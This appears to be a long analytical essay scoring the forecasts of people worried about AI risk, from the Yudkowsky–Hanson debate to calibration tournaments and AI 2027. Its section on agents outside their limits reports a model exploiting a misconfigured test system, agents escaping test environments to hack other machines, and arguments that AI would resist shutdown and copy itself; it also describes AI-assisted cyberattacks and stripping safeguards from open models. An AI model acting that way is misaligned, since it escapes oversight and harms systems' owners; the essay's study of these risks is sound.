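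Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky held his position with high confidence. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the published record of the debate, Hanson put the probability that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from "nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful" below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky's estimate could have been 90%, and the tone of his essays suggests that it was well above 10%. But if their forecasts were exactly 1% and 10%, the absence of any such leap would favour Hanson by a factor of only 1.1.

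Garfinkel also overstates one detail of Yudkowsky's forecast, writing that Yudkowsky thought economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. The figure was Hanson's, and Garfinkel himself quotes Yudkowsky's reply in a footnote, that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI has nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before the critical point. His forecast was still extraordinary, and Garfinkel is right that the reasons for it were weak. One was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, which suggests that a mind's program can be short. But a short program may still need an enormous amount of computation to become intelligent, as current models do.

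*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the debate more systematically. To avoid cherry-picking, it takes one long document and scores every prediction in it for which good evidence had since appeared. It finds that Hanson "probably does a little better", though it allows that a case could be made for anything from a tie to a clear win. Hanson was right that computing power and accumulated content would matter a great deal. But he also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which turned out to be a dead end. And he expected the first human-level AIs to be scans of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster than brain scanning, as Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

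Commenters on the 2023 review disagreed about many of the scores. The author had given Hanson the point on whether AI systems could easily share knowledge, since engineers can merge some neural networks by averaging their internal numbers. Two commenters would have given it to Yudkowsky, because merging works only for closely related networks and companies mostly train new models from scratch. One reader remarked that when people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time", a criticism that applies to both debaters.

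Yudkowsky thinks events went further in his direction than he had argued, because very simple designs became generally capable when companies added computation. He has also conceded that this could take AI to human level without the self-improvement he had described to Hanson. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI that speeds up AI research was Yudkowsky's central idea, and this fast rise supports it. But it is happening under human supervision in large companies with vast data centres and paying customers, which is much more like Hanson's picture than the basement project in Yudkowsky's old scenario.

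### Arguments that Garfinkel thinks were too weak

Yudkowsky recalls thinking in the early 2010s that the chance of doom was around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments made at the time had too many gaps to justify that. Most of them began with a sudden take-off, in which one AI gained a decisive lead before anyone could respond. A number of researchers later became less sure that take-off would be sudden.

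Defenders reply that "sudden" never had to mean within a week. A transition from slightly below human ability to far above it in one year, or even several, might leave too little time to fix anything. This reasonably defends the conclusion, but it stretches the original claim to fit almost any pace short of decades. AI has so far taken years to move through the range of human ability and is still improving quickly, so the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Even if AI does kill everyone, Garfinkel could be right that the argument for expecting it was weak.

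The coherence arguments are more technical. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can keep offering swaps and collect pennies for ever. The mathematicians John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences avoid circularity and a few other defects acts as if it maximises the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Yudkowsky opened a 2016 introduction to AI risk with an argument of this kind. If capable systems must avoid such losses, the reasoning goes, they will look like maximisers, and maximisers of almost anything can use more resources and power.

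Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the theorem does not restrict behaviour in this way. A robot that only twitches also maximises utility if its utility function ranks twitching highest. Another argument has to explain why AI systems would care about the state of the world in a way that makes power useful. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never meant the theorem to be the whole argument, and that competition between systems supplies the rest because wasteful ones lose. Either way, the argument gives no date or observable event, so it cannot count as a failed prediction.

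Garfinkel's last example is that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. This was too strong, because Yudkowsky's website told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In December 2021, six months before Garfinkel wrote, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) also paraphrased an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft and brought up the AI forecasts of a "teenaged futurist". The futurist was Yudkowsky himself, who in 1999 had predicted AI for 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky agreed that it was fair to mention the forecasts, but he thought it unreasonable to hold a 19-year-old in 1999 to standards that his later writing helped to spread, such as giving a range of probabilities.

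This excuse doesn't quite work for *The Plan to Singularity*, which gave a range of probabilities for nanotechnology and said that beliefs should take the form of "curves and probabilities". The range was too narrow. Garfinkel was looking for a lesson about overconfidence in dramatic forecasts, but the lesson in the passage is mostly a different one, that it is better to be plainly wrong and notice than to avoid error by being vague. That is also a good lesson, and following it would have improved some of Yudkowsky's later warnings.

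### What the critics of the review said

The most common complaint was that six bad predictions chosen from more than two decades of writing would make anyone look unreliable. One critic was confident that they could write a more damaging article about any other leading effective altruist. The same critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because Yudkowsky, unlike most teenagers with silly opinions about nuclear power, had founded an institute to act on his opinion. He also thought the forecast was unusually similar to Yudkowsky's current view that a new technology will probably kill everyone soon and that few other people understand the danger.

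Selection bias is less of a problem for the first two examples than for the rest. Yudkowsky based his career on his forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's AI, so a fair reviewer choosing by importance would have picked them too. They would be poor evidence if Garfinkel had searched hundreds of forecasts for the worst. They are still limited as evidence because they are old and there are only two of them, made at about the same time by someone who expected technology in general to move quickly.

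The other serious reply was that Yudkowsky got the most important question right. He took the dangers of advanced AI seriously when hardly anyone else did, and many people who once dismissed him have since moved towards his view. People who never made bold claims have no embarrassing ones to dig up, and one critic wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for opening up a subject, which is a different task from predicting next year's election.

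Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker but denied that originality makes his probabilities reliable. The first person to take a theory seriously may have been early because they saw further, or because they needed less evidence than other people. The reply also gives Yudkowsky credit for something narrower than it seems to. Events have confirmed that AI is enormously important, and that was the less controversial half of his view even within the movement. They haven't confirmed that it will kill everyone, and a person at 5% and a person at 95% could both have urged the world to pay attention. (How far anyone should defer to him is a further question, which also depends on whom else one could ask.)

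Garfinkel had given a 50% chance that he would find something to correct, and in later reflections on the discussion he corrected several things. He said that his main claim, about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, went beyond the evidence he had presented. He also said that he should have explained where the examples came from. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that a dramatic and mistaken belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he then realised that he could not show that the examples were representative. In hindsight, he would have added caveats to the coherence example or dropped it, and he clarified that he was not claiming a consensus against fast take-off. He still thought that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. The first two examples support that view of the young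 Yudkowsky, but the evidence in the later one is mostly a disagreement about arguments.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky did make one later forecast that anyone can score. In November 2021 he argued at length with Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the world through fast but fairly smooth growth. Yudkowsky expected something closer to business as usual followed by a sudden break. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but they struggled to find a question on which they differed because their views implied similar forecasts for the next few years. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school students.

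*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any International Mathematical Olympiad through 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked their reputations rather than money. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

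Yudkowsky's forecast gave an AI about twice the chance of reaching gold that Christiano's did, so the result should double the odds that a neutral observer gives to Yudkowsky's way of thinking. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's model of AI progress a 20% chance of being the better one should move to 33%. Had no AI reached gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.1. Christiano had worked this out in advance and promised to concede one "bit" of credit if an AI reached gold, which is the same as doubling the odds. A score one point lower would have missed gold.

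Both men also gave less than a 50% chance to an event that happened. At the bounds they stated, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Giving low odds to an event that happens is not necessarily a mistake, but other forecasters, including those in the XPT, also underestimated AI on this question.

The result also does little to settle the dispute behind the bet. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold, though they took up to three days over some problems and needed people to translate the questions into a formal language. A gradualist can cite that as evidence of gradual progress. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025, and both models did fail that problem, the sixth. The bet was about how soon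 AI would be good at mathematics. Either gradual or sudden progress could have produced a gold medal in 2025, and neither would have shown whether AI is likely to kill anyone.

### GPT-2 and the flood of fake text

The movement's warnings about particular harms are closer to what most people want to know. A well-known early one came from OpenAI in February 2019, when its staff included Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages over nine months, and in August two students at Brown University released their own copy of the full version. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported "no strong evidence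 of misuse so far".

Critics have long cited OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model as a case of crying wolf. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, and the company's fears about it look excessive, though the delay was a precaution with little downside. But OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and gave no probability or date for the abuses it listed. Those abuses did become common several years later, with much better models. By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable AI-written sites. Because OpenAI never said whether it was predicting abuse of GPT-2 itself or of later models, nobody can grade the warning fairly.

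### Open models and biological weapons

Warnings about bioterrorism were more specific. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that a "straightforward extrapolation" of AI progress suggested a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces for a large-scale biological attack, unless developers put safeguards in place. The three years ended in July 2026. Safeguards are hardest to maintain in open models, because anyone can download the trained weights and remove the safeguards.

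For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked 17 hackathon participants to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using an open model from Meta both in its ordinary form and in a version with the safeguards removed. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". But the study had no comparison group of people using only a search engine, so it could not show that the model added anything to what was already available on the internet.

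Controlled studies at first found little or no evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In 2024 RAND had teams plan an attack with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 participants and found a slight improvement with GPT-4 that could have been chance. The models have improved since then. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 answered 44% of its difficult laboratory questions correctly, against 22% for expert virologists working within their own specialities.

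But answering questions is easier than growing a virus. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so AI may still provide a modest benefit. But models at the start of Amodei's window evidently did not supply all the missing pieces for a beginner. Models at the end of it were considerably stronger, and the trial did not test them.

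No large biological attack with help from an open model appears to have happened by December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. If such models had added a 5% chance of an attack in each of the last three years, the chance of seeing none would still have been 86%. Amodei forecast a "substantial risk" of a capability, rather than of an attack, and "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%. His warning had a deadline but no probability. The prediction about open weights had no deadline or probability, and for now it is too vague to grade.

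### Hacking by AI

The forecast that AI would help criminals and spies break into computers has the best record of the four. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), by 26 researchers from institutions including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, covered about the next five years. It predicted that AI would do work that had required skilled people, making attacks cheaper, more numerous and better targeted.

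By 2023 there was little evidence of this beyond better-written phishing messages. The clearest turning point came in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

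Such attacks became frequent in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate, although AI was only suspected in many of the cases. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek.

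The strongest models are now more capable than known attacks have shown. The UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

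The 2018 forecast was right about the direction and the mechanism, but a few years early. The British agency found that the attacks of 2026 were existing kinds of attack made faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is very nearly what Brundage and colleagues had described. It also said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented almost all of them, so the evidence does not yet support warnings of attacks that nobody could stop. Safety researchers deserve credit for making the prediction in 2018, but the movement cannot claim the success alone. In January 2024 the same agency predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and by then a forecaster needed no special theory of AI to reach that conclusion.

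### Agents outside their limits

The remaining warning is closest to the movement's main fear. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off and would "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". He reasoned that a system that plans well will tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its designers intended, because doing so helps it achieve nearly any goal.

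For years Omohundro's idea was only an argument. A small real example came in September 2024, when OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system for the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the answer. OpenAI said that this reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", the technical names for Omohundro's idea, and noted that the model was trying to finish the task it had been given.

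The incidents went further in 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Reuters carried a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

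These cases support the people who gave the warning over those who thought it was confused. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that machines would have no urge to dominate because, unlike people, they did not evolve to compete for survival. Omohundro's argument does not depend on such an urge, and agents have now broken into machines that nobody told them to attack. Still, an agent that breaks out while pursuing an assigned task confirms less of the warning than one that breaks out to escape correction or keep power. Engineers might be able to stop the first kind by fixing the task or the containment.

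Omohundro's forecast has no date, and the phrase "without special precautions" makes it almost impossible to prove wrong, since developers always take some precautions. Scoring it would require a prediction of how often agents of a given ability will escape their constraints under a given set of safeguards, and what they will do afterward.

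## How forecasters did on questions about AI progress

People in the movement have published hundreds of forecasts that anyone can score, unlike Omohundro's warning, which has no date. Scott Alexander has written a list of predictions every year since 2014 and graded it afterwards. Most of the predictions concern ordinary matters, such as whether the Tokyo Olympics would go ahead on schedule in 2021, whether Bitcoin would pass $100,000 that year and whether he would be engaged by the end of it.

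Alexander grades a list by turning each probability below 50% into a prediction of the opposite, so a 20% chance that something happens becomes an 80% chance that it doesn't. *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that half of his 60% predictions came true, as did 77% of the 70% ones, 87% of the 80% ones and 91% of the 90% ones. All eight predictions at 95% or more came true. Of the 90 predictions not at 50%, 69 came true, compared with about 67 implied by his stated probabilities. He was less accurate than the prediction markets and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had the advantage of seeing Alexander's numbers first.

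Alexander had done worse in 2020. In Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, he found that he had been overconfident by about 10 percentage points that year, after being underconfident by 4 in 2019. Of his predictions at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, 53 of 78 came true, compared with the 59 his probabilities implied. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one year in fifteen if the events were independent, but these were not. Alexander attributed most of his misses to expecting the COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and to not foreseeing a dispute with *The New York Times* and its consequences.

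He acknowledged that this might be an excuse. A forecaster who is well calibrated over the long run should look a little underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in the occasional strange one. That seems right, and it matters for AI, where the past four years have been strange. But anyone can say the same after a bad year, so the claim needs a long record to support it.

Alexander is one practised forecaster, whereas LessWrong's reader surveys cover many people, with far fewer questions each. In the 2014 survey, 1,141 people answered ten trivia questions, on subjects such as the densest planet and the best-selling video game, and gave the probability that each answer was right. On average they expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40. People with closer ties to the site were less overconfident, though they may already have been better calibrated when they found it.

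Alexander, who ran the survey, first called the results horrible because readers looked wildly overconfident on the hard questions and wildly underconfident on the easy ones. Another user replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show this pattern if one sorts the questions after seeing how people did. Someone who correctly gives a coin an 80% chance of heads before every toss will look underconfident on the tosses that land heads and overconfident on the rest. The philosophy paper *Being Rational and Being Wrong* also questions how researchers conclude from such quizzes that people are overconfident.

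Readers did less well in later surveys, which were also smaller. In 2023, the 80 readers who answered every question in a small set of probability questions had an average Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than they would have got by always answering 50%. In 2024, about 240 readers guessed the number of rail stations in greater Tokyo, and none came within 10% of the right number, though on average they had given themselves a 20% chance of doing so.

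These records are evidence against the charge that rationalists only profess humility, because some rationalists do score their own predictions and publish bad results. They are much less useful for judging forecasts about AI. Alexander picked his own questions, many about his house, friends and habits, and none of the predictions he left unredacted in those two years was about AI progress.

### The tournament of 2022

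In the XPT, people with stronger credentials answered such questions. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and revised them through four stages of deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the process to reward accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast more accurately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

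Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
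| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four happened largely because language models improved much faster than most people expected. If they carry only as much information as a single question, the factor is about three. Both groups gave a lower probability on the Olympiad question than Yudkowsky had in his bet with Christiano.

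Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not sceptical about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them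 more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about new technology, and not only from knowledge of AI.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, but it would have predicted AI benchmark results very poorly. Trend extrapolation is the more interesting comparison because it requires no theory of what intelligence is or where it will stop. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

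Forecasters had also made this error about AI before 2022. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### People who expected fast progress

A survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, comes closer to testing the movement itself. The 421 respondents, most of whom found the survey through X or the site's newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

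| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% (at first reported as 66.3%) | 85.8% |
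| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column is the closest thing available to a direct test of how well calibrated worried people are about AI progress. Participants could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer, and about 77% of the 906 ranges across the seven questions contained it. This is a good result, but little more than a third of participants gave usable ranges. They also all answered the same few questions, so one surprising outcome could shift the whole figure, and the revenue outcome nearly did.

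The overall FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because two errors largely cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still filling in the survey, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high after it. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance.

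The same people did worse on questions about danger than on questions about ability. Their median forecasts were 60% that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for hacking from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to high. All three happened. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. On the weapons question, people who worry about AI more than almost anyone underestimated how soon it could help a novice with such weapons, at least in OpenAI's judgement.

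### The surprises of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in November 2025 with a panel of 339 experts, and asks for new forecasts about once a month. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a prominent effective altruist, sits on the panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts with those of researchers, superforecasters, the public and the heads of AI companies.

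One LEAP question used a measure from the evaluator METR, the length of software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that AI can finish 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

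FrontierMath was another large miss for the LEAP panel. Todd, who began making LEAP forecasts in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, again higher than most. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 many months earlier. On this question, they did considerably better than the LEAP panel, even though they were a self-selected group with a high p(doom) and the panel was chosen for its expertise. But this is only one benchmark, and the AI Digest's starting figure came from OpenAI's own tests, which gave o3 a higher score than Epoch AI's did.

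Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he split the difference between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread the scale. If a score doubles each period and has just gone from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points per period will predict 12% four periods later, while one who keeps doubling the score will predict 64%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

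He found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He writes that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. This is a rule of thumb, since the leaders seldom give the probabilities needed to compute a Brier score. Forecasts that are off by up to a factor of three would also count as poor in any tournament. The leaders' inside knowledge helps them forecast, but having products to sell may bias them. Still, a listener in early 2025 who discounted the companies' statements entirely would have been further from the truth than one who believed them and added a year.

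Nearly all forecasters underestimated how soon AI would solve major problems in mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

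A median of 2054 is hard to score, because the median researcher could also have seen, say, a 5% or 10% chance of success by 2026. But people who stated a probability for an early date did little better. Todd had argued publicly in March 2025 that AI might match humans at most work by 2030, yet he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, his Brier score on that question will be 0.86.

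### The sceptics' record

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to forecast the breakthrough in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised exaggerated claims about language models for years, was badly wrong when he called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus's forecasts about harm have done better than his forecasts about progress. He has written that two of his warnings from December 2022 came true, one about a flood of AI-generated misinformation and one about chatbots contributing to people's deaths. He was grading himself, but the growth of unreliable AI-written news sites supports him on misinformation. His record is a good reason to judge forecasts of progress and forecasts of harm separately. A person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still predict its harms, perhaps because even weak and unreliable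 systems can cause harm.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer, has made predictions about the business of AI. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), by the programmer Dan Luu, examines them because Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year before. Revenue at Alphabet, which owns Google, grew by 15% in 2025 and at Microsoft by 17%, and both grew faster in early 2026.

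Luu criticizes Zitron's reasoning as much as his results. Zitron relied on an outside company's estimate of Facebook's audience, although Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also argued that Google was in trouble because one executive had harmed its search engine. Even if that were true, it would not have stopped Google from growing through YouTube and cloud computing. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* sums up Luu's findings as one wrong prediction after another.

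Zitron could reply that Meta is still dying. Luu considers this defence and thinks it would go against the spirit of what Zitron said. Anyone who predicts doom without giving a date can use the same defence, and a reader who rejects it from one side should reject it from the other. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including the enthusiast Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong too, so his low opinion of Zitron doesn't come from sympathy with technology enthusiasts.

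In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who has since been working with an AI forecasting company, thinks this was probably true at the time but that the models are now close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

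### Where caution was right

Economists and other cautious forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most of LEAP's forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that there hasn't been one. The revenue figures contradict this less than they seem to, since $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of American GDP. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's biggest problem, over three times the true figure, and some expected job losses to cause a surge of concern.

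Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people who expect rapid progress predict, but become useful only as fast as people who expect slow progress predict. Employment and GDP data fit this pattern, but revenue data don't. A forecaster who relied only on the rule that AI always beats expectations would have predicted progress in mathematics well but effects on jobs badly.

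### What the errors mean

Superforecasters who underestimated AI were overconfident in the sense that matters for calibration, even though their forecasts might seem cautious. Giving a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold meant giving a 97.7% chance of no gold, a bold forecast for a technology that was already changing quickly. Critics who call the movement overconfident usually mean that it expects too much to happen, but a forecast that little will happen can be just as overconfident.

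Like Alexander's wrong guesses about 2020, these misses mostly come from one shared assumption, so they should not be counted as separate failures. Here the assumption was that progress would slow down or return to its older rate. The right response is to drop that assumption and widen one's ranges. Raising every future forecast by a fixed amount would be risky, because the trend may change, and then everyone who had made that adjustment would be wrong together.

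The recent record gives little support to the charge that people worried about AI exaggerate its progress, but it matters much less for estimates of extinction risk. If Carlsmith had been certain that dangerous systems would become feasible, his six steps would have multiplied to 8% instead of 5%. For the superforecasters who reviewed those steps, the same change would raise the product only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their estimate was low because they were confident that humanity would recover from an AI disaster, and mathematics benchmarks don't test whether it would.

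Faster progress could still change the later steps. If AI becomes dangerously capable in two years instead of twenty, people have less time to learn how to control it, and governments have less time to react. But the same systems may also speed up safety research. Anyone who wants to raise or lower a p(doom) because of the events of 2026 has to argue that one of these effects is larger, and the forecasting record does not show which.

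## AI 2027 and the repeated revision of its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the movement's most widely read forecast. It is a story that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems become better programmers than any human, take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. The authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the prose. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

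The dates in *AI 2027* depend on a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, and an accompanying computer model was meant to show that such a date was plausible. Nearly all the later arguments and revisions concern dates like this one, rather than whether AI would then kill people.

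### How the model turned a trend into a date

The simpler version of the model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can usually finish. In early 2025 it was about 15 minutes. The forecasters assumed that it would double every 4.5 months at first, and each of them chose how long it would have to be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

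At a constant rate, ten doublings take 45 months and turn 15 minutes into about a month and a half of working time. The forecasters gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case ten doublings would take 29 months. They also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research, which brought the date closer still. The program repeated the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates. The forecasters preferred a second version, which started from a guess about when AI would master a set of machine-learning research problems and then added estimated delays for what those problems leave out.

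The year in the title was the single most likely year (the mode), which can be much earlier than the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

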